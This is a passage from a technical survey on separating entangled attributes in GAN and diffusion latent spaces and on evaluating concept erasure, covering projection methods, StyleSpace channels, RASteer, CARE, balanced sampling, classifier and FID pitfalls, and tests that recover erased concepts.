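Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that pictures alone can't determine which directions keep attributes separate. Suppose that glasses depend on z₁ and age on z₂, both independent and following the standard bell curve. Define two new numbers:

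u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2.

The numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A second generator can take u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and then run the first generator. It produces each picture as often as the first generator does, but changing u₁ alone changes both glasses and age. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which generator made them, so no method that uses only the pictures can find the right numbers for both generators. The theorem shows that for any code with at least two independent numbers, there are infinitely many such mixtures.

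The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the model and the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer treatment of the theorem, stresses that unsupervised disentanglement may still be possible in practice. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs with six unsupervised methods, the random seed and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

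Sorting samples into positive and negative labels them, so the theorem doesn't apply to a direction computed from those samples. In the second generator, faces with glasses tend to have high values of both u₁ and u₂. The difference between the mean of faces with glasses and the mean of faces without them points along (0.71, 0.71), and moving in that direction changes glasses without changing age.

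That works because glasses and age are independent here. When their directions overlap, labels for glasses locate the boundary but don't determine which way to cross it. In the first toy example, where age is the first number, the moves (−0.6, −0.8) and (0, −1.25) both lower the glasses projection by 1. The first also lowers age by 0.6, while the second leaves it unchanged, but finding this difference requires information about age.

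*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves something similar for generators trained with labels. A number in the latent code is consistent with glasses if the glasses never change while the number stays fixed, and restricted to glasses if changing the number changes nothing else. Labelling only glasses guarantees consistency but not restriction, and erasure without side effects needs restriction. Labelling the remaining attributes as well guarantees both.

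Shu and colleagues compared 864 models and found that, in practice, the two properties often occurred together. They explain this by the models' built-in tendencies, and think it has misled researchers into believing that labels for one attribute are enough. A few labels for the other attribute can help a great deal. In the experiment with object size and viewing angle, Träuble and colleagues reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 by using 100 examples labelled for both.

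### Does age belong to "glasses"?

All of this assumes that age is a separate attribute, which the erasure should leave unchanged. Computing the mean difference does not separate age from glasses, so whoever picks the samples also decides what "glasses" means. Someone who clicks only on reading glasses will get a direction more strongly associated with old age than someone who also clicks on sunglasses.

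The choice also affects the evaluation, because the participants in the user study saw CelebA's list of attributes, which includes "Young", before they judged the pairs. If the list had left out age, some of them might have reported that only the glasses had changed.

Träuble and colleagues discuss the same choice for foot length and body height, which are strongly correlated, although people can easily imagine a tall person with small feet. A model that only has to produce typical people can treat both traits as a single "size". They give several reasons to separate the two anyway: the correlation may not hold for other groups, someone may want to change one without the other, and decisions based on the code may need to ignore a protected attribute. For erasure, the second reason usually matters most, because the aim is to show the same person without glasses rather than a typical person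 without them.

Attributes can be separated without being made statistically independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated attributes can't be represented in independent parts of a code, even with full labels, and proposes making the parts conditionally independent instead. The parts for glasses and age could then be correlated across all faces, as long as they were independent among people of the same age.

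Some attributes are harder to separate even in principle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative. A direction for toxicity that contained no negativity might miss part of what makes text toxic.

The overlaps that Wang and colleagues measured also depend on how each concept is defined. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for "horse". Anyone who wants to erase horses presumably wants to erase mares as well, which means that much of this overlap is between the concept and part of itself. Donkeys may also overlap considerably with horses, but finding out would require an estimate that excludes mares, foals and ponies.

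## Can an attribute be separated from the ones it is entangled with?

If moving along the direction for glasses also changes a face's age, the simplest remedy is to subtract the part of that direction that lies along the age direction. Let n be the direction for glasses and a the direction for age, both of length 1. The corrected direction is

q = n − (n·a) · a.

The direction q = n − (n·a)a is at right angles to the unit vector a, because q·a = n·a − (n·a)(a·a) = 0. Shen and colleagues proposed this projection for InterFaceGAN and call it conditional manipulation.

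In the toy latent space, where n = (0.6, 0.8) and age depends only on the first number, q = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). An erasure can still use n to decide which codes have glasses, and use q only to move them:

ẑ = z − (p − t) / (n·q) · q.

The code z = (1, 2) has a projection of p = 2.2 onto n, and the threshold t is 0.9. Since n·q = 0.64, shifting the code along q gives (1, 0.375). Its projection onto n is now 0.9, the same as after the shift along n, but its first number stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.22, so the person's age doesn't change.

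Changing one attribute without the other requires a longer move, 1.63 instead of 1.3. In general, the move is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long, where c is the cosine between the two directions. For glasses and age in PGGAN, c is 0.38, so the move is only 8% longer. With a cosine of 0.9, it would be 2.3 times as long, and the generator might no longer produce a convincing face.

Protecting several attributes takes more care, because they may overlap with each other. PGGAN's glasses direction has cosines of 0.38 with age and 0.52 with gender, and age and gender have a cosine of 0.49. Subtracting 0.38·a and 0.52·g, where g is the gender direction, removes their common part twice. The result has a projection of −0.25 onto a, so adding glasses would make people look younger. The correct amounts are 0.16·a and 0.44·g. Haas and colleagues give the general formula, with the unwanted directions as the columns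 of a matrix V:

q = (I − V · (VᵀV)⁻¹ · Vᵀ) · n.

The inverse of VᵀV accounts for the overlaps. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a PGGAN face became older and more masculine when they added glasses, but kept its age and gender when they used the corrected direction. With the corrected direction, however, part of the hair blended into the background. They suggest protecting a background direction as well.

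### Projection in the h-space

Haas and colleagues tested projection on five directions in a diffusion model, for smiles, glasses, age, gender and hats. They edited 100 random faces along each direction, before and after projecting out the others, and measured how much each attribute's CLIP score changed. They repeated this ten times with different seeds. The table shows the average changes for three of the edits, before and after projection.

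| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

The original glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection removed most of this unwanted change, and the hat edit then changed almost nothing but the hat. But the corrected glasses direction still changed the hat score by 0.36, nearly as much as it changed the glasses score, and the corrected age direction affected glasses about as much as the original age direction had.

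A right angle between two directions guarantees only that editing along one leaves the activations' projection onto the other unchanged. This protects the other attribute only if that attribute depends on nothing but the projection. The measurements may also be at fault. The researchers found the directions with a classifier trained on CelebA's labels but scored the pictures with CLIP, which may count different things as a hat. CLIP's gender score changed by exactly 0.66 for four of the five original directions, which suggests that the score had reached a ceiling. If so, the original directions were even more entangled than the table shows.

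### Why projection fails in W

In StyleGAN's W space, moving a face along the age direction adds glasses even though the age and glasses directions are nearly perpendicular, so projecting out the glasses direction changes the age direction very little. When Shen and colleagues moved faces along the age direction, the age score rose by 0.54 on average, the glasses score by 0.20 and the gender score by 0.03. In StyleGAN's Z space, where the age and glasses directions overlap, projection kept the glasses from appearing.

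Moving a face parallel to the fitted boundary between faces with and without glasses can still add glasses. This could not happen if the true boundary were flat and the researchers had located it exactly, so either the true boundary is curved or the fitted one is slightly wrong. Shen and colleagues suggest that a non-linear classifier might locate the boundaries better.

This failure matters less for erasing glasses than it seems, because the erasure moves codes along the glasses direction, not the age direction. In W, moving along the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.41 and changed the age and gender scores by less than 0.1 each. In PGGAN, it raised the glasses score by 0.24, the gender score by 0.37 and the age score by 0.19. A boundary fitted in W might therefore have caused fewer side effects than the mean difference that Moon and colleagues used there, which is skewed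 towards whatever varies most with glasses.

### Single channels in StyleSpace

Another option is to look in the space of style channels instead of W. Each number in W influences every channel of a StyleGAN layer, whereas each style channel scales just one feature map. To find out whether this makes the styles less entangled, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes for which more than 5% of the faces were positive and more than 5% negative, and trained models to predict these attributes from the codes.

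StyleSpace Analysis scores Z, W and the style space (StyleSpace) on disentanglement and completeness. The disentanglement score is 1 if each number in the code helps to predict at most one attribute. It was 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for StyleSpace. The completeness score is 1 if each attribute depends on only one number. It was 0.21 for Z, 0.57 for W and 0.87 for StyleSpace.

These scores assess each number in a code separately, rather than directions that combine several numbers. Codes in Z spread equally in every direction, so its axes have no special meaning. A clean direction could run diagonally across them without raising either score. The results show that StyleSpace is easier to search, but they don't rule out clean directions in Z.

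To find the channels for an attribute, Wu and colleagues collect pictures that show it and compare them with the average of all generated pictures. For each example and channel, they subtract the channel's overall mean and divide by its overall standard deviation. If μ is the average of the resulting values and σ is their standard deviation, the channel's score is

θ = |μ| / σ.

A channel scores 4 if the examples lie on average 2 standard deviations above the mean, with a spread of 0.5. A channel where they lie on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but with a spread of 2.5, scores only 1, because many of the examples don't share the high value. Computing the score requires no negative samples, which helps with an attribute such as blond hair, where the negatives would have to include every other hair colour.

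Wu and colleagues first used 1,000 examples of each of 26 attributes and checked the 30 highest-scoring channels by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute cleanly, and for 14 of those, such a channel ranked first. They found four such channels for glasses.

The other ten attributes had no clean single channel: bags under the eyes, big nose, high cheekbones, young, arched eyebrows, brown hair, big lips, bushy eyebrows, chubby and straight hair. Many of them tend to occur with another attribute in the training photographs, as big lips do with skin colour and high cheekbones with smiling. "Young" has no single channel because wrinkles, grey hair and glasses have separate ones. This helps someone who wants to erase glasses without changing the other signs of a person's age. A different search, limited to channels that mainly affect the eyebrow region,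 found a clean channel for both arched and bushy eyebrows.

Far fewer examples can be enough. Wu and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 20 and 30 examples of sideburns, smiles and grey hair, and counted a search as successful if one of the five highest-scoring channels was among those they had already verified. When they searched only channels that affect the relevant part of the face, such as the mouth for smiles, more than 92% of searches with 20 examples succeeded. More examples help because fewer irrelevant channels then score highly by chance. If the 6,048 channels in the search were independent and followed bell curves, the best score among irrelevant ones would typically be about 2 with 10 examples and 0.8 with 30.

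### How clean are the channels?

To compare StyleSpace with other methods, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency. They edit a face until a classifier's score for the target attribute has changed by a set amount, then measure how many standard deviations the scores for the other attributes have moved. They use the classifier's raw score because its yes-or-no answer can be misleading. For example, a lipstick classifier may fail to recognise lipstick on a man, but its raw score still rises when he wears a stronger shade.

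Editing a single style channel to change gender, grey hair or lipstick altered other attributes less on average than using directions from InterFaceGAN or from Härkönen and colleagues' principal components. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction also added wrinkles, and its lipstick direction sometimes changed who the person appeared to be. The comparison did not include glasses.

Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, tested StyleSpace on glasses, and it performed badly. The channel it selected changed the glasses score by 0.40 and the other scores by 0.76 on average, a ratio of 0.53. Yan and colleagues choose channels by how strongly a classifier's output responds to a small change in each one, and their best channel for glasses had a ratio of 7.31. They conclude that StyleSpace fails to detect the channels for glasses. But two of the three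 glasses channels they list are also among the four that Wu and colleagues found, so the problem may be how StyleSpace ranked the channels in this test, which used only about 20 to 50 positive samples.

Yan and colleagues also found a single channel for "young", but it mainly smooths or wrinkles the skin and leaves the hair and eyebrows unchanged. For such attributes, they change several channels in one layer together. This allows larger changes, but it is hard to choose how many channels to change and how far to move each one, and their grey-hair edit sometimes failed.

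Both papers edit individual pictures and don't alter the generator. In principle, style channels also offer a simple way to erase an attribute from the generator itself. StyleGAN2 computes each style as a weighted sum of the numbers in w plus a constant. Setting the weights for the glasses channels to zero and choosing suitable constants would therefore give every face the same values in those channels. Whether fixing all four channels would remove every pair of glasses is untested.

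### Protecting named concepts in a diffusion model

Diffusion models have no such channels, so researchers have returned to projection. RASteer, by a different team of Wu and colleagues, adds projection to the steering method CASteer. When the target was Sonic, CASteer also acted on most of Snoopy's activations. In one of the team's pictures, CASteer turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

RASteer takes a list of retained concepts and corrects the target's direction f as follows, separately for each layer and denoising step:

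1. Compute a direction for each retained concept, in the same way as for the target. The space that these directions span is the retain subspace.
2. Split f into a shared part, which lies in the retain subspace, and a specific part at right angles to it.
3. Calculate the overlap o, the squared length of the shared part. Since f has length 1, o lies between 0 and 1.
4. Remove a fraction 1 − o of the shared part, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction d, which replaces f in CASteer's formula.

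Suppose f = (0.8, 0.6) and the only retained concept lies along the first axis. The shared part is (0.8, 0), so o = 0.64 and RASteer removes 36% of the shared part. This leaves (0.512, 0.6), which becomes d = (0.65, 0.76) after scaling to unit length. The table shows how steering with each direction changes two activations at CASteer's usual strength of b = 2.

| Method | Direction | Retained activation (1, 0) becomes | Target activation (0.8, 0.6) becomes |
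|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.28, −0.96) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| RASteer | (0.65, 0.76) | (0.16, −0.99) | (−0.47, −0.88) |
| Full projection | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Full projection leaves the retained activation unchanged, but it also leaves all of the target's shared part, the 0.8 in the first position. If that part contains much of what makes Snoopy recognisable, such as a white cartoon body, he may survive the erasure. Wu and colleagues show a picture in which he does. RASteer reduces the target's shared part too, but in this example it barely protects the retained concept. With a smaller overlap, such as f = (0.2, 0.98), o is 0.04 and RASteer removes 96% of the shared part. The rule therefore protects retained concepts least when they overlap most with the target and so most need protection.

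Correcting the direction can also help the method detect the target. A patch with the activation (−0.9, 1) has a strong target-specific part, but its projection onto f is −0.12, so CASteer leaves it unchanged. RASteer changes it because its projection onto d is 0.18. Some of the 21% of Sonic's activations that CASteer missed may be cases like this.

### RASteer against CASteer

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used FID to measure how much the images of a retained concept differed from the original model's, and a CLIP-based classifier to test whether a concept was still recognisable.

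| Test | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts detected (612 before erasure) | 24 | 13 |
| Snoopy erased: pictures in which Mickey is recognised | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Snoopy erased: FID for Mickey | 180 | 82 |
| Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob erased: FID for Pikachu | 106 | 58 |
| Rembrandt erased: pictures in which his style is recognised | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Rembrandt erased: FID for Van Gogh | 310 | 184 |
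| Rembrandt erased: FID for Picasso | 188 | 117 |

RASteer does better on every line, though its FID of 184 for Van Gogh still indicates a large change. It also erased Snoopy more thoroughly. The classifier recognised him in 10.8% to 13.3% of RASteer's pictures, compared with 35.0% to 40.4% of CASteer's, depending on how many characters the researchers erased together.

Only part of this gain comes from the corrected direction. Without the correction, RASteer should be the same method as CASteer, yet it left Snoopy recognisable in only 25.4% of pictures, fewer than CASteer did. For Van Gogh, uncorrected RASteer had the higher figure, 51.7% against 33.3% for CASteer. The two implementations evidently differ in some other respect, so the fairest test of the correction is to compare RASteer with and without it. In that comparison, the correction still substantially improved both erasure, with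 recognition of Snoopy falling from 25.4% to 10.8%, and preservation, with the FID for Mickey falling from 171 to 82.

The evidence for removing only part of the overlap is much weaker. With full projection, the classifier recognised Snoopy in 12.1% of pictures, compared with 10.8% for RASteer. If the paper used 240 pictures per concept, as its percentages suggest, the difference is three pictures. For Van Gogh, full projection cut recognition to 11.2%, far below RASteer's 32.9%, although the pictures stayed closer to his style by other measures. Full projection also changed the retained concepts less, so someone who cares mainly about preservation might reasonably choose it.

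Nudity has no obvious neighbours to put on the list, so Wu and colleagues retained six everyday concepts: person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench. Images generated from ordinary captions changed less than with CASteer (average perceptual difference, or LPIPS, of 0.304 versus 0.351), so a short list can protect more than the concepts on it. Steering fewer layers also helps. Leaving out the group of layers that contributed least to the erasure lowered the average FID for retained characters from 70.8 to 61.7 without making Snoopy, the erased character, easier to recognise.

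### Cleaning the target vector

CARE, the method by Upman and colleagues, makes a similar correction to AdaVD's target vector t, to take out what the target shares with similar concepts. It records the value vectors b of a few retained concepts, usually six, which it calls anchors. It then replaces t with

d = (C + γ·I)⁻¹ · t,

where C is the average of b·bᵀ over the anchors and γ is a positive number. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie in directions where the anchors have large values. Linear discriminant analysis corrects a mean difference in the same way, but with the spread of the samples in place of C. The gate still uses the original t, so CARE recognises the target with one vector and removes it with another.

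If t = (0.8, 0.6) and the anchors lie along the first axis with an average squared length of 1, the formula divides the first component of t by 1 + γ and the second by γ. The result points along (0.41, 0.91) when γ = 0.5 and along (0.06, 1.00) when γ = 0.05, which is almost a full projection. A very large γ gives the direction of t again, so the method reduces to AdaVD.

In Upman and colleagues' tests, γ behaved more like a switch than the dial between erasing and preserving that they describe. When they erased the actor Bruce Lee, his CLIP score at γ = 0.10 was 30.0, about the same as in the original model, which shows that too much protection (a low γ) can prevent an erasure altogether. At γ = 0.20 his score was 17.2, and raising γ further to 1 made almost no difference. Melania Trump's score also dropped sharply between γ = 0.10 and 0.20, from 29.4 to 21.6.

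The choice of anchors also matters. Anchors closely related to Bruce Lee raised his score after erasure from 17.2 to 22.9, because the formula then protected part of what identifies him. They also worsened the FID for Tom Cruise from 6.53 to 9.98. This is a problem because the concepts closest to the target need the most protection.

With suitable anchors, CARE mostly improves on AdaVD. In the main test, erasing Bruce Lee lowered his CLIP score to 18.4 with CARE and 20.7 with AdaVD, and the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD. For Van Gogh, the CLIP score fell to 23.6 with CARE and 24.9 with AdaVD, and three of the four retained artists changed less with CARE. But when the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, AdaVD lowered Mickey's score further, to 19.9, compared with 22.6 for CARE. CARE's correction adds 1.2 seconds of preparation and less than 1% to the time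 for each picture.

Two measures of preservation also give conflicting results. After CARE erased Snoopy, the FIDs for Mickey and SpongeBob were 4.4 and 7.4, slightly better than AdaVD's. But in an appendix table, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 23.9 and SpongeBob's from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left both almost unchanged. SpongeBob's score fell about as much as Snoopy's did when SPM was used to erase Snoopy. Upman and colleagues treat CLIP scores as secondary, but drops this large are hard to reconcile with FIDs near zero, so the claim that CARE preserves similar characters better than AdaVD needs another test.

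### Balancing the samples

The methods so far correct a direction after computing it. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* instead balances the samples used to compute it. Four yes-or-no attributes (glasses, gender, smile and age) give 16 possible combinations, such as a smiling young woman with glasses. The method picks a combination at random, then picks a generated face that has it, and repeats until it has 1,000 faces. The faces with and without glasses then include about equal numbers of men and women, and of older and younger people. The direction for glasses is the mean difference between these two groups.

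The researchers compared this with InterFaceGAN on PGGAN, using samples of the same size. The table shows how much each glasses direction changed the scores. Positive numbers mean more masculine or older.

| Glasses direction | Glasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| InterFaceGAN with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced samples | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

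For each unit of change in glasses, gender changed by 0.87 with the original direction, 0.37 after projection and 0.22 with balanced samples. Projection did slightly better for age edits, where gender changed by 0.11, compared with 0.13 with balancing. In W, where InterFaceGAN's directions were already fairly disentangled, the two methods performed about equally well. In a StyleGAN that produced smaller images, W was more entangled and balancing helped considerably.

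The toy latent space shows why some entanglement remains. Suppose that half of all faces count as old and half wear glasses. In a random sample, lowering the glasses projection by 1 along the mean difference also lowers age by 0.6. If the groups with and without glasses each contain equal numbers of old and young faces, the mean difference becomes (0.37, 1.53), and age falls by 0.25. It still falls because "old" covers a range of ages, and among the old faces, those with glasses are older on average. Matching each face with glasses to one without glasses of exactly the same age would remove the remaining entanglement and give the direction (0, 1), which is also the direction projection gives.

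Rare combinations limit the method. Each of the 16 combinations needs about 62 faces, so a combination that occurs once in 10,000 pictures requires about 620,000 pictures. The researchers generated a million with PGGAN. When they run out of faces for a combination, they either skip it or reuse faces, and they report that the results worsen only gradually. Each additional attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes would produce 1,024, more than the number of faces in the sample.

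A text-to-image model can generate rare combinations of attributes when prompted. One can write separate pairs of prompts, with and without glasses, for young women, old women, young men and old men, instead of comparing "a person with glasses" with "a person". Both prompts in a pair then specify the same age and gender. This balances the samples only as far as the model follows the prompts, and it does not balance traits that the prompts leave out, such as grey hair.

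## How can one tell that the attribute is gone?

Researchers judged most of the erasures described so far by generating pictures and counting how many still showed the attribute. For example, the target feature ratio of Moon and colleagues is the share of pictures from 10,000 random codes in which a classifier finds the attribute. Their 0.42% for fringes in ProGGAN means 42 pictures, and another 10,000 codes could easily have given 30 or 55. Even a count of zero would leave some doubt, because a generator that draws a fringe in 0.03% of its pictures has a 5% chance of producing none in 10,000. At that rate, a website that makes a million faces a day would still produce about 300 with a fringe.

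The ratio also misses codes that random sampling almost never produces. If only one code in a billion gives a fringe, the ratio will almost certainly be zero, but someone who knows that code can get a fringe every time. A low ratio is good enough for users who don't choose their codes, but it doesn't show that no input produces the attribute.

### One classifier for labelling and scoring

In the main experiments on faces, the same classifier sorted the generated pictures into positive and negative samples and later measured the target feature ratio. Suppose that 6% of faces wear glasses with dark frames, which the classifier detects, and 4% wear rimless glasses, which it misses. The faces with rimless glasses end up among the negative samples, so the mean difference points towards dark frames. Retraining then removes the dark frames, and the measured ratio falls from 6% to zero, although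 4% of faces still wear glasses. The result will also look better than it is if the classifier misclassifies eye shadow as glasses, because removing eye shadow will then count as removing glasses.

The user study suggests that such errors can be large. About half of each participant's 500 pictures came from the original StyleGAN and half from the altered one, so the 48 faces with glasses before erasure are 19% of the pictures from the original, and the 3 after erasure are 1.3% of those from the altered one. The classifier had found glasses in only 6.16% before erasure and 0.19% after. By either count, more than nine-tenths of the glasses disappeared, but the classifier apparently missed about two-thirds of those in the original generator's pictures. The figures after erasure are harder to compare, because each participant judged a generator altered with their own labels.

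If the error rates are known, one can correct the count. Let s be the share of true cases that the classifier detects, f the share of other pictures that it wrongly flags, and m the measured ratio. The true ratio is

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.32 and f = 0, the measured 0.19% becomes 0.6%, still only half of what the participants found. The formula assumes that the erasure doesn't change s, but it may, because the glasses that remain may be the ones the classifier is worst at detecting. The error rates should therefore be measured on pictures from the altered generator.

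Nudity detectors have similar problems. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested one that researchers use to judge erasure and found an overall accuracy of 68%, with 21% missed detections. *VisualErase* reports that another, NudeNet, often flagged censored or harmless pictures.

The test is more circular when the classifier also guides the training. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) uses NudeNet to guide its erasure, so it presents NudeNet's counts as a "same-classifier diagnostic" and scores the main experiment with a different detector. The diagnostic also shows that one picture per prompt can be misleading. With a single starting noise for each of 200 prompts, NudeNet flagged 7 pictures from Receler and 9 from ESD. With 20 starting noises per prompt, it flagged 251 out of 4,000 from Receler and 212 from ESD, which reverses their order.

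A second classifier is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If it is trained on the same labels with a different random seed, it won't share the first one's accidental quirks, but it will share the labellers' errors. Human judges are a better check on those errors, provided they don't know which generator made each picture.

A low count can also come from ruined pictures, whoever does the counting. A generator that produced only grey squares would have a target feature ratio of zero. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that when a detector flags few pictures, this doesn't establish that the pictures still show the requested scene.

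### What FID can miss

Most papers use FID to check for such damage. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) gives the formula, in which m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two sets of pictures and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

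Suppose this feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the original generator's pictures. If an erasure shifts every picture by 3, the FID between the old and new pictures is 9. If it shifts only a group that makes up 1% of the pictures by the same amount, the average moves by 0.03 and the standard deviation rises to 1.044. The FID is then 0.0028, about 3,200 times smaller, although the pictures in that group are damaged just as badly.

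When researchers compute FID against real photographs, damage to a small group can even lower it. The generated pictures already differ from the photographs, and the damage may happen to bring their overall average closer. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a later project by some of the researchers behind the GAN method, reports such a case. When MACE erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID improved from 13.20 to 12.98, but the share of pictures that correctly showed a closely related concept fell from 48% to 24%.

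The benchmark takes the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target as related concepts and generates ten pictures of each. For Pikachu, these concepts include yellow things such as bananas and lemons. The original model drew a recognisable banana in 8 out of 10 pictures, but only in 2 after ESD erased Pikachu and in 1 after Receler did. For lemons, the count fell from 9 to 3 with ESD and to 1 with Receler. Ten pictures are enough to detect drops this large, but not to distinguish 8 from 6.

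Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted random noise until its features had the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The result still looked like noise, but its FID was 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, had already lowered FID substantially without improving the pictures, by matching the mix of object classes in the two sets being compared.

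FID detects the loss of large groups. When Chen left out two of the ten classes in a set of small photographs, a test based on FID detected the omission in 93% of trials with only 200 pictures per set, more often than the measure he proposed. But those two classes made up about a fifth of the pictures, and the groups at risk from an erasure can be much smaller.

One remedy is to compute FID separately for each group and average the results with equal weight, as *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) does for rare combinations of age, sex and ethnicity in chest X-rays. Each group must then have the same number of pictures, because small samples inflate FID. In Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of features from real photographs was 24.3 with 2,000 pictures per set and 2.0 with 25,000.

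### A deliberate search for the fringe

Moon and colleagues also tested whether someone could deliberately bring the fringe back. They searched the ProgGAN trained on CelebA-HQ for codes that produce a fringe, starting from 10,000 random codes. A second classifier, trained from a different random seed, counted the fringes the search produced.

| Generator | Fringes in random samples | Fringes after a deliberate search |
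|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.54% | 14.28% |
| After erasure | 0.96% | 5.54% |

The erasure made fringes harder to find, but the search still produced them in 5.54% of pictures, more often than the original generator does without a search. The original generator drew 3.7 times as many fringes as the altered one before the search, but only 2.6 times as many afterwards. The recovered pictures were poor, with an FID of 38.39 compared with 24.00 before the search.

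These figures come from one search with a fixed amount of effort, so a more thorough search might find more. They do show that retraining changed which codes produce fringes but didn't fully remove the generator's ability to draw them.

### Blocking a word or removing an ability

Researchers have often recovered supposedly erased concepts from text-to-image models. This suggests that many erasures break the link between a word and a concept but leave the model able to generate the concept. A test that prompts the model only with the concept's name can therefore miss this remaining ability.

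*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that make the concept itself unlikely. One can't tell the two apart from ordinary pictures. An unaltered model produces a coherent picture even when given a string of random letters, so a coherent picture without a dog doesn't prove that the model can no longer produce one. The researchers therefore ran several tests of whether models could still produce an erased concept, using ten objects and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept with ordinary prompts and in one of these harder tests, and how often it still recognised unrelated concepts.

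| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, harder test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, whole U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all five methods look successful. In the harder test, UCE's models generated the target almost as often as unrelated concepts. STEREO, the task vector method and gradient ascent left much less of the target, but they also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The task vector method reverses a direction in the weights, as Tiwary and colleagues did with GANs, while gradient ascent trains the model to make the target less likely. A good result in one test doesn't guarantee one in another. In a different test, STEREO's models generated the target in 21% of pictures.

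Most of the methods that remove directions from diffusion models seem to belong in the same group as UCE. CASteer, AdaVD and SAeUron leave every weight unchanged. Double projections, OCE and PARSE change how the model processes the prompt, but not the layers that turn the result into shapes and brushstrokes. Such methods may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a low count of images showing the concept with ordinary prompts shouldn't be taken as evidence that the concept is gone.

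### VisualErase: training on pictures instead of words

*VisualErase* tries to remove the generator's ability to draw a concept. It starts with pairs of pictures, in which one shows the concept and the other is an edited copy of the same scene without it. For Van Gogh's style, 100 source pictures each have ten realistic copies. For Taylor Swift, it uses 50 pairs in which the copy has a different face.

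Let x be the compressed form of the source picture and x′ that of its copy. Ordinary training mixes x with noise ε and rewards the model for predicting ε, which leads back to x. *VisualErase* instead asks which prediction would lead to x′, and the answer is

ε′ = ε + √(α_t / (1−α_t)) · (x − x′).

Here α_t sets the mix of picture and noise, as before, and x − x′ is what the edit removed, such as Van Gogh's brushwork. The model therefore learns to treat the brushwork as noise and remove it. Moon and colleagues use similar pairs to train a GAN, but they make the second picture with a latent direction instead of an image editor.

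The model learns this prediction with both the source picture's prompt and an empty prompt. A third loss term keeps its predictions for the edited copies the same as the original model's. In one recovery test, eight earlier methods still produced Van Gogh's style in 46% to 74% of cases, while *VisualErase* produced it in none. Training with only the source pictures' prompts raised that to 66%, so nearly all of the gain came from the empty prompt. Training with both kinds of prompt but without the third term raised FID from the original model's 14.0 to 22.0, and adding the term lowered it to 14.7.

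Across seven recovery tests, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. The style tests used 50 cases each, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The face recogniser used to count Taylor Swift recoveries was also used in building the training pairs. Three of the tests produced eight recoveries in total, and the researchers judged from the pictures that none looked like her. Inspecting the pictures is the right kind of check, but judges with no stake in the method would be more convincing. The main results measure preservation by FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions, which can't show whether the model can still produce images in Monet's style.

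### AEGIS: erasing a family of meanings

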